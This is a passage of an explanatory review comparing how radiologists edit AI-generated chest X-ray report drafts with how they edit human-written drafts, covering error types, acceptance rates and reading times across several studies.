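The quality of the models accounts for part of the gap. Abdulaal and colleagues list scores out of 100 for how well each system's statements agree with the original reports in MIMIC-CXR: 50.4 for MAIRA-2, 37.2 for SAE-Rad, 36.9 for CheXagent and 30.0 for the baseline. The cases in MAIRA-2's review were also fairly easy. Five of the 20 examinations were normal, and the reports had a median of two abnormalities each. The reviewing radiologist pointed out that intensive care and post-operative patients often have several interacting abnormalities.

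Instructions probably explain much of the rest. Bannur and colleagues asked for "clinically necessary" edits only. Abdulaal and colleagues reused their design, including an impact scale on which a personal preference about reporting style counts as "no implications". In their SAE-Rad study, the radiologist gave the edited sentences 198 error labels, of which 105 were "other" rather than a named type such as an omission or a wrong location. Most of the "other" errors carried no clinical risk, and many may have been matters of wording, which a ReFiSco annotator would have left alone.

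How often a line needs editing also depends on how many claims it contains. MAIRA-2 is meant to put at most one observation in each sentence, while SAE-Rad often rules out three or four abnormalities in one. Suppose that each claim in a draft has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A line with one claim then needs an edit 10% of the time, but a line with four needs one 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). SAE-Rad's reports also often describe a finding as stable compared with earlier examinations. The radiologist had no earlier images, so couldn't confirm this.

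The exercises also covered different parts of the report. Version 0 of ReFiSco contains only impressions, version 1 contains findings and impressions, and the other two studies used findings. Findings sections contain many normal statements that are true of most patients, so radiologists would probably leave fewer lines unchanged in impressions than in findings, even if the models were equally good.

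### What each kind of edit repairs

Bannur and colleagues published all 25 corrections to the MAIRA-2 reports, along with the type of error each one fixed.

| Error in the draft | Rewrites | Deletions | Insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Wrong classification, such as "normal" for an enlarged heart | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| More specific than the image allows | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong location | 2 | 0 | 0 |
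| Wrong change over time | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Imprecise anatomy | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 2 | 12 |

A deletion usually removes a false finding. In one of the examples that Huang, Banerjee and colleagues gave their labeller, the draft mentions a feeding tube in two lines, but the patient has no feeding tube. The correct edit is to delete both lines, so one error leads to two deletions. Repeated errors like this may help explain why version 1 has relatively more deletions than version 0. GPT-4 wrote the version 1 impressions from ClsGen's findings, so anything ClsGen invented could appear in both the findings and the impression.

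Some deletions remove repetition or contradictions rather than false findings. In another example, the annotator deletes "Multiple lung nodules" because an earlier line already described them. In the MAIRA-2 review, both deletions were of the sentence "The bony structures are intact", which contradicted other lines in the same drafts about a worn spine or thinning bones. A reader could notice this kind of contradiction without the image, but would need the image to know which line to remove.

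A rewrite usually means the draft described the right thing but got a detail wrong. The MAIRA-2 reviewer corrected the location of an infiltrate (a hazy patch in the lung) from the left lower lobe to the lingula, part of the upper lobe. In another report, the reviewer corrected pacemakers in two chambers of the heart to one pacemaker with a lead in one chamber. The reviewer also changed "cholecystectomy", the removal of the gallbladder, to "prior abdominal surgery", because surgical clips on an X-ray don't prove which operation the patient had.

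Rewrites can also change how strongly a report raises a possibility. In an example from Delbrouck and colleagues, the draft listed infection among the possible explanations for cloudy areas at the base of both lungs. The radiologist rewrote the sentence to say that infection "is of concern". The list of possible causes stayed the same, but a doctor reading the new version has more reason to look for an infection.

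Three of the 11 rewrites added something the draft had left out. For example, the reviewer extended "The lungs are well expanded" to mention emphysema in the upper lungs. Counting every rewrite as a wrong statement and only insertions as omissions would therefore miss three of the 15 omissions.

All 12 insertions corrected omissions. Six of the omissions had no implications for treatment, including two nipple shadows that someone might mistake for lung nodules, a forked rib and two statements that the patient had no fluid around the lungs. Four had minor implications. The other two were the only significant errors in the review: two broken ribs, and an infiltrate that called for treatment such as antibiotics.

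Insertions are the hardest edits for radiologists because nothing in the draft prompts them. If a draft places a pacemaker lead in a particular chamber, the radiologist knows where to look and what to check. But if it leaves out a broken rib, the radiologist has to search the image much as if there were no draft, and then notice that the draft doesn't mention the fracture. A radiologist who only checks the draft's statements against the image can correct every false one and still sign a report with a serious omission.

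The reason for the examination can prompt a radiologist to add a line when nothing in the draft does. The patient with the broken ribs had come in with chest pain, which the fractures explained. In one ReFiSco example, the patient had suffered trauma, so the annotator added a line ruling out displaced rib fractures and a pneumothorax.

After checking each draft against the image, the MAIRA-2 reviewer also read the original human-written report, which radiologists don't have in live practice, and made any further edits based on it. Bannur and colleagues included this step because their software did not show the images as well as a hospital viewer would. Some of the 12 insertions may therefore have come from the human report, and a radiologist working only from the image might have made fewer.

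In the SAE-Rad study, the radiologist could not insert new sentences but still used the "omission" label 30 times, so they must have added at least some missing details to existing sentences. This probably raised the number of edited lines, and a finding that didn't fit into any existing sentence could have gone uncounted.

### Newer drafts

Later evaluations show that results depend heavily on the model. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, published in June 2026, three thoracic radiologists each rated reports on the chest X-rays of 478 emergency department patients without knowing who or what had written them, giving 1,434 ratings per model. They recorded a serious, clinically significant disagreement in 5.3% of ratings for AIRead, 24.5% for MAIRA-2 and 43.0% for Lingshu. In the earlier review, two of MAIRA-2's 20 reports (10%) had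 a significant error, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of 25%.

Newer sentence-level counts are scarce. The most useful come from *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), in which radiologists, ignoring style, found no errors in 97.4% of the sentences from MAIRA-2's successor. The study counts missing sentences separately but groups errors that call for a deletion with those that call for a rewrite, so it can't show whether the balance between deletions and rewrites has changed.

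Omissions remain common in a model from October 2026. For *CPVB-RG* (2026), one radiologist assessed 135 AI chest X-ray reports and two others reviewed the assessments. They judged 82 reports (60.7%) completely correct and 39 (28.9%) correct apart from minor omissions. Another eight mixed correct and incorrect statements or lacked important findings, and six were completely wrong. So 39 of the 53 faulty reports needed only additions. The sample deliberately covered a wide range of abnormalities, so these shares don't predict what a hospital would see on an ordinary day.

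Radiologists also differ in how much of a model's text they keep. Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, tested a tool that suggests the next words while the radiologist types. Three radiologists used it on the same 50 X-rays. Overall they accepted 59% of the suggestions, but the individual rates were 68%, 66% and 41%. Some of this variation may come from differences in the suggestions, because the model bases them on what the radiologist has already typed as well as on the image.

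The tool shows suggestions in grey, and the radiologist presses Tab to accept one or keeps typing to reject it. A suggestion therefore enters the report only if the radiologist accepts it, whereas a line in a full draft stays unless the radiologist removes or changes it.

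## How the same edits fall on drafts written by people

Senior radiologists revise residents' drafts every day, and they also find things to correct when researchers show them reports that a colleague has already signed. An edit rate for AI drafts is therefore hard to judge without comparing it to the rate for drafts written by people.

### How much senior radiologists change residents' drafts

In Basel, the number of changes depended heavily on the type of examination. Vosshenrich and colleagues counted an average of 0.3 added or deleted words per radiograph report, 2.8 for ultrasound, 6.4 for CT and 6.7 for MRI. An average of 0.3 means that at least roughly 70% of the radiograph reports had no counted change. CT reports in Basel are about four times as long as radiograph reports but had about twenty times as many changes, so length explains only part of the difference. The number of changes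 also varied by specialty, averaging 9.2 per report in neuroradiology and 1.5 in breast imaging.

Most of the AI drafts researchers have studied are for chest X-rays, so the low radiograph figure is the closest comparison. But that figure understates how much help the residents needed, because it leaves out changes that came from discussing the case with a senior colleague.

First-year residents at Osaka Metropolitan University needed far more correction on CT and MRI reports. *Evaluation of radiology residents' reporting skills using large language models* used GPT-4o to compare 900 of their first drafts with the reports that board-certified radiologists confirmed. Half of the drafts came from the first three months of the residents' year and half from the last three. The table shows the share of reports with at least one revision of each kind.

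| Revision by the senior radiologist | First three months | Last three months |
|---|---|---|
| Added a finding the resident had missed | 61% | 46% |
| Deleted a finding | 29% | 20% |
| Added a statement that an abnormality was absent | 44% | 32% |
| Corrected the wording of a finding | 42% | 33% |
| Corrected the interpretation or diagnosis | 13% | 8% |
| Proposed a further test or treatment | 5% | 5% |

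Additions of missed findings outnumber deletions by about two to one, so omissions are a common fault in human drafts as well. The rates in the first three rows fell by more than chance would explain. The fall in wording corrections was of borderline statistical significance, and after nearly a year senior radiologists were still correcting the wording in a third of the reports. The researchers suggest that phrasing depends partly on the corrector's subjective judgment. The wording figures are also among the least reliable. On 100 test reports, GPT-4o's answers matched an experienced radiologist's about 85% of the time for missed findings but only 69% for wording.

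Edit rates like these include changes that don't necessarily reflect disagreement about the patient, as when a senior radiologist adds a harmless cyst to the report or tidies a sentence. Research on residents who work alone at night is concerned with missed abnormalities and wrong interpretations. *Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents* reports that many earlier studies found few discrepancies between residents' preliminary reports and the final ones, so the edit rates can look alarming by comparison.

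*Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (Verdone, Cardall and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to summarise how 5,000 breast imaging drafts by residents at a US health system differed from the final reports. The most common problems in the drafts were unclear descriptions (35%), inconsistent terminology (32%) and omitted key findings (28%). These percentages are rough, because GPT-4o estimated them by reading all 5,000 summaries at once.

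The institution has 18 senior radiologists who teach breast imaging. Some report the size and location of every cyst, while others write "benign cysts in both breasts". One may therefore keep a resident's list of cysts while another cuts it to a single line, although both would give the patient the same advice.

Verdone and colleagues also asked four senior radiologists and four residents to judge 100 pairs for themselves. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.77 on whether the resident had omitted or added a significant finding, but only 0.60 on whether the resident had misused or left out a technical descriptor. Much of the difficulty was in deciding whether a changed descriptor mattered clinically or was only stylistic.

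### The same editors with AI and resident drafts

The most direct comparison gives the same radiologists both kinds of draft without telling them which is which. *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Chen, Varma and colleagues, 2024) reports such a comparison for CheXagent, which also appeared in the SAE-Rad study. Eight radiologists each received 30 of 50 chest X-ray examinations from MIMIC-CXR. The four residents each wrote 10 reports from scratch and edited 20 CheXagent drafts. The four senior radiologists each edited 10 drafts by residents and 20 by CheXagent, in random order.

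| Task | Average time per report |
|---|---|
| Resident writes from scratch | 156.4 seconds |
| Resident edits a CheXagent draft | 99.9 seconds |
| Senior radiologist edits a resident's draft | 83.0 seconds |
| Senior radiologist edits a CheXagent draft | 79.7 seconds |

Drafts saved the residents 36% of their time. But the residents typed their reports, and most radiologists dictate, so the saving in a hospital could be smaller. Chen and colleagues suggest a comparison with dictated reports next.

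The source of the draft made no significant difference to the senior radiologists' times. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that CheXagent's drafts were of high quality, but the study was too small to show that the times were equal. The senior radiologists edited 80 CheXagent drafts and 40 resident drafts in total, and the times varied widely. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a 95% interval from about 20 seconds faster with CheXagent to about 13 seconds slower. Even equal times would not prove equal editing, since a radiologist may spend most of the 80 seconds looking at the image.

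After submitting each report, the radiologists gave their reasons for any edits. Residents edited 52.5% of the CheXagent drafts for content, such as a missing finding, a false one or the wrong severity, and 32.5% for style. For senior radiologists, the figures were 51.3% and 27.5%. Chen and colleagues don't report how many drafts were edited for both reasons, so the share that residents edited for at least one of them could be anywhere from 52.5% to 85%. Even so, a hospital that counted every edit as an AI error would include many changes of style.

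These reasons cover only the CheXagent drafts, so the study can't show whether senior radiologists restyle residents' drafts just as often. The senior radiologists said that CheXagent's drafts made writing more efficient in 61.3% of cases and residents' drafts in 70.0%. They saw a benefit for interpreting the image in only 7.5% of cases with either kind of draft.

The figures also differ greatly from those in the SAE-Rad study, where one radiologist edited or deleted 84% of CheXagent's sentences. Here, about half of the reports needed no change of content, even though a report usually contains several sentences that could be wrong. The two studies had different readers and instructions, and may have used different versions of the model.

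In some hospitals, a resident or junior radiologist may edit the AI draft before a senior radiologist sees it. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* tested this arrangement with real patients. Two junior radiologists reported each examination separately, one with a draft from the model Janus-Pro-CXR and one without, and a senior radiologist then reviewed and revised the reports. The average quality score was 4.36 with the AI draft and 4.12 without it, a difference of about a third of the typical spread between reports. Scores also varied less in the AI group, possibly because the drafts prevented some of the weakest reports.

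### What reviewers change in signed reports

A finished report is a harder standard for an AI draft than a resident's first attempt, because a radiologist has already taken responsibility for it. Sharma and colleagues tested MAIRA-X, the successor to MAIRA-2, against finished reports at Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Nine radiologists reviewed the AI reports and the original reports for 600 chest X-ray examinations without knowing which were which. Half of the examinations reflected the hospital's intensive care, emergency and inpatient work. Every examination in the other half showed at least one line or tube, such as a catheter or breathing tube.

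Two senior radiologists and one resident reviewed each report, ignoring style. After excluding examinations with incomplete reviews, the researchers had 1,683 reviews of each kind of report.

| Result | AI reports | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences without an error | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| Reports with at least one wrong sentence | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Reports with at least one omission | 12.7% | 8.0% |
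| Reports with a critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Reports needing no change | 79.3% | 84.6% |

The AI reports look almost identical to the human ones in the first row because it leaves out omissions, which account for most of the difference. Omissions affected about 60% more AI reports than human ones, while wrong sentences affected only about 12% more.

The critical errors also differed in kind. Pneumothorax accounted for 18.1% of critical errors in the AI reports and 6.9% in the originals. A radiologist who moved from checking colleagues' work to checking MAIRA-X drafts would have reason to look for pneumothorax more deliberately.

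The gap between the AI reports and the human-written originals was wider on the hospital's usual mix of patients than on the examinations chosen because they showed tubes. For the usual mix, reviewers flagged 155 sentences or omissions in the AI reports and 105 in the originals. For the tube cases, which were harder, they flagged 214 and 197, so the count rose more for the originals.

Reviewers wanted to change 15.4% of the original reports for reasons other than style. Some of those changes corrected mistakes. Others may have resulted from how the study was set up. GPT-4o had cleaned the hospital's reports and merged parts of the impression into the findings, and the reviewers didn't have all the information the original radiologist had about the patient.

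Much of the flagging reflected disagreement between reviewers. Of the 302 sentences or omissions flagged in the original reports, 258 (85%) were flagged by only one of the three reviewers, as were 295 of the 369 (80%) in the AI reports. In one original report, one reviewer added a healed fracture of the upper arm, another added that there was no free air under the diaphragm, and the third changed nothing. In one AI report, two reviewers agreed that the draft gave the wrong location for a catheter tip but named different veins, while the third accepted the draft.

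Only one radiologist normally edits a draft in live work, so the log can't show which edits a colleague would also have made. Sharma and colleagues could check this for critical errors, because the three most senior radiologists reviewed every report that anyone had marked as critical and decided by majority. The rate of critical errors fell from 4.6% to 3.1% for AI reports and from 3.0% to 1.2% for the original human reports. The AI rate went from about one and a half times the human rate to about two and a half times. The initial rates had included false alarms from individual reviewers, which made the two kinds of report look more alike than they were.

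### Lenient and strict standards

The size of the gap also depends on how good a report has to be to pass, as Eui Jin Hwang of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues showed in *Radiology* in September 2025. They tested KARA-CXR, a model trained on 8.8 million chest X-ray reports. According to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), seven thoracic radiologists judged reports on chest X-rays of 1,539 people, drawn from intensive care, an emergency department, health checkups and a public outpatient collection. The comparison with radiologists' own reports excluded the intensive care patients.

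In Hwang and colleagues' study, judges decided whether each report was acceptable as it stood or after minor revision. The researchers prepared no reference reports, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*. With minor revision allowed, 88.4% of the AI reports and 89.2% of the radiologists' reports passed, a difference that could easily be chance. With no revision allowed, 66.8% and 75.7% passed, a clear difference. About 22% of KARA-CXR's reports therefore needed only minor revision, against 13.5% of the radiologists' reports, so the AI's extra faults were mostly small.

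AI drafts can fall behind human ones on serious matters even when they nearly match them on details. Radiologists found 51.3% of the reports by the model CXR-LLaVA and 54.0% of the original reports acceptable without revision. But they rejected 22.0% of the model's reports outright, compared with 12.0% of the originals, so the gap in acceptable reports grew when minor revision was allowed.

| Model | Standard | AI reports that met it | Human reports that met it | Gap in percentage points |
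|---|---|---|---|---|
| KARA-CXR | At most minor revision | 88.4% | 89.2% | 0.8 |
| KARA-CXR | No revision | 66.8% | 75.7% | 8.9 |
| CXR-LLaVA | At most minor revision | 72.7% | 84.0% | 11.3 |
| CXR-LLaVA | No revision | 51.3% | 54.0% | 2.7 |
| MAIRA-X | No critical error | 95.4% | 97.0% | 1.6 |
| MAIRA-X | No change needed, ignoring style | 79.3% | 84.6% | 5.3 |

Whether human or AI reports rate better can depend on which disagreements count. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, the emergency department comparison that included AIRead and MAIRA-2, the three thoracic radiologists also rated the original human reports. They recorded a serious, clinically significant disagreement in 13.9% of those ratings, compared with 16.8% for the model MedGemma. When milder disagreements that could still affect the patient were also counted, the rate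 was 30.3% for the human reports and 27.9% for MedGemma, a difference small enough to be chance. AIRead had lower rates than the human reports on both measures, at 5.3% and 20.3%.

The human baseline varies as much as the models do. Reviewers found critical errors in 3.0% of the original reports at Mayo Clinic, while the emergency department's radiologists had serious disagreements in 13.9% of ratings. The patients, reviewers and definitions differed. A drafting model with serious errors in 10% of its reports would look worse than the Mayo Clinic radiologists but better than those in the emergency department.

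This variety makes the evidence hard to combine. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* but calculated no pooled averages, because no two studies measured the same outcome in a compatible way. In one large chest X-ray study they cite, reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports.

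### Similar scores, different edits

Two sets of drafts can pass equally often and still need different corrections. In Hwang's study, the AI reports identified 81.2% of the X-rays with a referable abnormality (one that calls for further attention), compared with 59.4% for the radiologists' reports. But the AI reports were correct about only 81.0% of the X-rays without one, compared with 93.6% for the radiologists' reports.

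Suppose that 200 of 1,000 X-rays have a referable abnormality. The rates above would then give these numbers:

| | AI reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays missed (of 200) | 38 | 81 |
| Normal X-rays wrongly reported as abnormal (of 800) | 152 | 51 |

An editor who caught every one of these errors would delete about four false findings from the AI drafts for every missed abnormality they added. In the human drafts, the same editor would add more than they deleted. MAIRA-X's drafts, by contrast, had more omissions than the original human reports. The habits radiologists form when checking the work of residents, who often miss things, may therefore suit one drafting model and not another.

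### How much of an edit rate belongs to the AI

At Mayo Clinic, reviewers wanted to change 20.7% of the AI reports and 15.4% of the original ones. The 5.3-point difference suggests that, roughly, only about a quarter of the AI rate is beyond what reviewers would have changed in their colleagues' signed reports. The same calculation gives 27% for KARA-CXR (33.2% against 24.3%) and 6% for CXR-LLaVA (48.7% against 46.0%).

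The remainder includes real errors, such as missed fractures, that can harm patients even though radiologists make them too. CXR-LLaVA's 6% is also misleading by itself, because the model had nearly twice as many reports rejected outright as the radiologists did.

The subtraction also uses signed reports as the baseline, but in a teaching hospital the alternative to an AI draft is often a resident's draft. Senior radiologists change residents' drafts more than they would change a colleague's finished report, at least for first-year residents reading CT and MRI. An AI draft could therefore need less editing than the resident's draft it would replace. To find out, researchers would have to give the same senior radiologists both kinds of draft for similar images, as Chen and colleagues did, but also count the deletions, rewrites and insertions in each and record which were only stylistic.

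## How often whole reports are signed unchanged, and how fast

A report counts as unchanged only if the radiologist keeps every line and adds nothing, so the share of unchanged reports is usually lower than the share of unchanged lines. In the MAIRA-2 review, for example, the radiologist left 90% of the lines unchanged but only 6 of the 20 reports. Studies of whole reports often also time the radiologists, and a few follow them long enough to see whether their habits change.

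### Reading times with and without a draft

Eun Kyoung Hong, a radiologist at Mass General Brigham in Boston, and colleagues published two experiments on AI-drafted chest X-ray reports in 2025. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes the first. Five radiologists reported 758 X-rays from a public collection, once without AI and once starting from drafts by AIRead, a model from the Seoul company Soombit.ai. With the drafts, the average time per X-ray fell 42%, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds.

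Two thoracic radiologists scored the reports from both sessions out of five for agreement and quality. Scores were significantly higher overall with drafts, although the medians were the same with and without them (5 for agreement and 4.5 for quality). The readers also found more abnormalities with drafts, detecting 87.4% of those in the lining of the lungs, up from 77.7%.

The drafts also influenced how the radiologists interpreted the images. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent* shows an X-ray for which the draft reported "scattered pulmonary granulomatous calcifications", which are usually harmless scars of old infections. Four of the five radiologists included the calcifications in their reports, and only one kept the finding of a nodule, which can call for follow-up scans. The edited reports can't show whether the draft corrected those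 four radiologists or misled them.

One reader, who was sceptical of the drafts throughout, took longer with them than without. Someone who interprets the whole image and then checks a draft against it has an extra task. A draft therefore saves time only if it reduces typing or the time spent examining the image, and an average reading time doesn't show which of these it reduced.

The session with drafts also came second, so practice on the same X-rays may have made the radiologists faster. In a smaller study described by EMJ, eight readers reported the same 35 chest X-rays three times in a fixed order. They averaged 88.1 seconds in free text, 37.3 seconds with a structured template and 25.0 seconds with a template and AI. About 80% of the total saving came before the AI was involved, from the template, practice or both.

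Radiologists' impressions of their own speed can't replace timing them. The three radiologists who tested the tool that suggests the next words rated its effect on their writing speed at 4, 5 and 4 out of 5. But Pellegrini and colleagues measured a fall from 114.3 to 105.4 seconds per report, a difference that could be due to chance.

Another reason to want the AIRead result repeated elsewhere is that the study's corresponding author disclosed an employment relationship with the model's developer, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*.

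### Why readers accepted more drafts over time

The second experiment by Hong and colleagues tracked acceptance of the AI drafts as well as reading time. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, five radiologists worked with drafts of the findings section for 756 public chest X-rays. The drafts came from KARA-CXR, the model Hwang and colleagues tested.

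| | Start of the experiment | End of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts accepted without revision | 54.6% | 60.2% |
| Average reading time | 25.8 seconds | 19.3 seconds |

The readers accepted 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays without changes, and 52.6% for abnormal ones. They changed almost a third of the drafts for normal X-rays, probably to remove false findings or adjust the wording, since there was no abnormality to add.

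Acceptance probably didn't rise by 5.6 percentage points just because the later X-rays included more normal ones, with no change in the readers. Acceptance was only 16.3 points higher for normal X-rays than for abnormal ones, so the share of normal X-rays would have had to grow by about 34 points, which is unlikely in a planned experiment.

Accepting more drafts without edits explains little of the time saved. Suppose editing a draft takes 20 seconds longer than accepting it. Accepting another 5.6 drafts in every hundred would then cut the average time by 1.1 seconds, but the average fell by 6.5 seconds. Even if accepting a draft took no time, the extra acceptances could explain only about half of the fall. The readers must also have become faster at accepting drafts, editing them, or both.

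Hong and colleagues interpret the rise in acceptance as "growing confidence" in the drafts, and Applied Radiology calls it growing trust. That trust could be well founded, because after a few hundred drafts a radiologist may have learned that the model is reliable about heart size but unreliable about small nodules, and may check the nodules more closely.

Practice alone could have the same effect. A reader who rewrites "no effusion is seen" on the first day may leave it unchanged once the phrase is familiar. Chen and colleagues found that senior radiologists edited 27.5% of CheXagent's drafts for style, so readers would need to stop making only a fraction of these edits to raise acceptance by 5.6 points.

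Fatigue is also possible. If each radiologist read all 756 X-rays at about 22 seconds each, the reading took more than four and a half hours. Or the readers may have lowered their standards and let through omissions they would have corrected at the start.

These explanations make different predictions about incorrect drafts. With practice or well-founded trust, readers would correct as many real errors at the end as at the beginning. With fatigue or lower standards, they would correct fewer, though fatigued readers would recover after a break. The acceptance rate combines correct and incorrect drafts, so researchers can't use it to distinguish these explanations unless they know how many errors each draft contains. Some researchers plant errors themselves for this reason.

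Hong and colleagues caution that the greater comfort with unmodified drafts "did not necessarily impact the diagnostic accuracy of the final reports", and that the changes in time and acceptance may not be clinically meaningful. They want studies in live practice to test whether long exposure to drafts changes what radiologists consider a good enough report.

A high enough acceptance rate can show that something is wrong. In *AI and Chest X-Rays*, published by the Radiological Society of North America, Hong estimates that 15–20% of AI-generated reports contain an unsupported statement. If that is right, a radiologist who accepts more than 85% of drafts unchanged must be signing some unsupported statements. A 60% acceptance rate would not by itself show this.

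Practice may explain some of the time saved in the AIRead study. In the second experiment, readers became 6.5 seconds faster even though they had drafts throughout. If readers in the AIRead study gained as much from practice between their two sessions, that would account for a little under half of the 14.4 seconds they saved.

### Northwestern: a small saving and many edits

The three live-practice studies with published times all ran the clock while the radiologist looked at the image as well as while they wrote.

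| Study | What was timed | Without drafts | With drafts | Published record of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern | Documentation, starting when the radiologist opened the examination | Mean 189.2 seconds | Mean 159.8 seconds | Word changes per draft and examples |
| Singapore | From opening the X-ray to finalising the report | Median 2 minutes | Median 32 seconds | AI findings removed or added |
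| Janus-Pro-CXR | From starting to examine the X-ray to completing the junior radiologist's report | Mean 147.6 seconds | Mean 120.6 seconds | An example but no counts |

At Northwestern, Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 reports that radiologists wrote from AI drafts with an equal number that the same radiologists had written just before they started using the model. The drafts saved 29.4 seconds per report, or 15.5%, with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 51 seconds. A matched group of Northwestern radiologists who did not use the drafts got no faster over the same period.

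Radiologists' times vary so much that few are close to the average, and seven of the 22 radiologists were slower with the drafts. The published saving of 29.4 seconds is close to the simple average of the 22 individual savings (28.5 seconds), which gives a radiologist with 20 reports the same weight as one with 3,267. Weighting by the number of reports gives a saving of 18.5 seconds per report.

| Radiologists | Reports with drafts | Average saving per report |
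|---|---|---|
| Busiest user | 3,267 | 2.8 seconds |
| Second-busiest user | 2,993 | 58.7 seconds |
| Third-busiest user | 1,927 | 0.8 seconds |
| Other 19 radiologists | 3,793 | 9.1 seconds |

The second-busiest user accounts for about 79% of all the time saved. Huang and colleagues repeated their analysis without each radiologist in turn and found a significant saving every time, so the result for a typical radiologist doesn't depend on this one person, although the department's total does. A manager can't tell from a time log whether that radiologist had found an efficient way to use the drafts or had stopped checking them closely.

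Radiologists changed most drafts considerably. Huang and colleagues measured the word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, added or deleted, divided by the number of words in the draft. The median was 0.31 for chest X-rays, or about 19 word changes in a 60-word draft, and 0.63 for other X-rays.

They don't give the share of reports signed unchanged, but the error rates put an upper limit on it. At least three-quarters of the chest reports had an error rate of 0.16 or more, and at least three-quarters of the other reports had one of 0.40 or more. So radiologists left at most a quarter of the drafts unchanged, compared with well over half in the KARA-CXR experiment.

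Style probably accounts for part of that difference. The model can take the radiologist's name as an input, but according to the supplement by Huang and colleagues, in live use the team entered one standard name for chest X-rays and one for other radiographs to keep the format uniform. The drafts therefore did not imitate whoever was editing them, and radiologists whose names were not used had more to reword. The Northwestern drafts also included conclusions, while KARA-CXR wrote only findings, and the Northwestern radiologists were signing reports on real patients.

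Some of the published examples show edits that clearly changed the findings. In one, the draft described fluid in the lungs as improved, and the radiologist changed this to "is unchanged". In another, the draft for a painful knee described the joint spaces as preserved and mentioned mild arthritis behind the kneecap. The radiologist instead reported narrowing on the inner side of the joint and mild arthritis in all three compartments. In a report on a lung transplant candidate, the radiologist added a poorly defined nodular area, new since the previous X-ray.

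Each edited word was associated with about 1.2 more seconds, so a report with 30 edited words took roughly 35 seconds longer than a similar one with none. A score for how much the clinical content had changed was not significantly related to time once the analysis included the number of edited words. A busy radiologist therefore has a reason to leave harmless wording alone. But all the measured factors together explained only a quarter of the variation in time, so the number of edits is a poor guide to how long a radiologist spent on an examination.

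To compare quality, other radiologists interpreted the images from 800 examinations themselves, then rated the signed reports without knowing which had started as drafts. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy, and they rated the text of chest reports slightly higher when the radiologist had used a draft. Radiologists later added a correction to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of those written without, but these counts include only errors that someone noticed.

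At Northwestern, every radiologist who used a draft also had to attest that they had interpreted the images independently and amended the text as needed. The attestation makes clear who is responsible, but it doesn't show how long the radiologist looked at the images.

The team has since extended the approach to CT. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (2025) previewed a study of 52,230 CT examinations, in which radiologists could again choose a template containing the draft. A record of the edits radiologists made in that study would be especially useful, because senior radiologists change more in CT reports.

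### Singapore: normal X-rays in 12 seconds

The largest time saving reported in live work comes from Changi General Hospital, where Sridharan and colleagues timed eight radiologists on 1,054 chest X-rays. For X-rays in the "normal" category, the median time from opening the image to finalising the report fell from 2 minutes to 0.2 minutes (12 seconds), including looking at the image, checking the AI's result and signing.

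The software, not the radiologist, classified an X-ray as "normal" if the detection model found none of its ten target abnormalities. The 12 seconds is therefore how long radiologists took to sign when the AI had found nothing, including any cases in which it was wrong.

The times for the two rounds also came from different systems, the first from the hospital's image archive and the second from the AI platform. Nearly all the first-round medians are exactly 2 minutes, while the second-round times include fractions of a minute, which suggests that the archive logged only whole minutes. If so, the true first-round median could have been anywhere from about one to three minutes, and the saving anywhere from 80% to 93% instead of exactly 90%.

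Some of the saving may have come from radiologists reading the same X-rays a second time, after a month to learn the tool. Sridharan and colleagues acknowledge that the saving may also be partly because the tool was compulsory. They report that average turnaround fell from 876 to 82 minutes, but they measured it from the start of a reporting session, and most of that time was X-rays waiting in the queue.

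Radiologists elsewhere work at a pace close to twelve seconds per report even without drafts. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, 11 radiologists read 18,680 chest X-rays in their daily work, with a detection model's results visible for two months and hidden for two. When the results were hidden, they averaged 13.1 seconds from opening the image to transcribing the report for X-rays in which the model had found no abnormality. A short time is therefore weak evidence that a radiologist signed a draft without checking it, unless that radiologist's usual pace is known.

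In both studies, radiologists saved the most time when the AI found nothing. In the 18,680-image study, seeing a clear AI result cut the average time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds, while seeing a suspected abnormality made no difference. In Singapore, the median time fell by 88% for X-rays with no findings, 63% for those with one finding and 43% for those with three or more. But when a report lists no findings, nothing in the text prompts a hurried radiologist to look for one the AI missed.

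Sridharan and colleagues recorded edits by counting findings rather than lines of text. The radiologists agreed fully with the AI's findings on 539 X-rays (51.1%), removed at least one finding from 492 (46.7%) and added at least one to 33 (3.1%). These counts add up to ten more than the total, so ten X-rays must have had both a removal and an addition. The full-agreement figure is the study's closest measure of how often drafts were accepted unchanged, but it doesn't include changes to the free text.

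The overall figures include 415 X-rays on which the AI found nothing, so the radiologists had no finding to remove. If all 492 removals came from the other 639 X-rays, where the AI had flagged an abnormality, the radiologists removed something from 77% of them. They agreed fully with the AI on only about a fifth of the 639.

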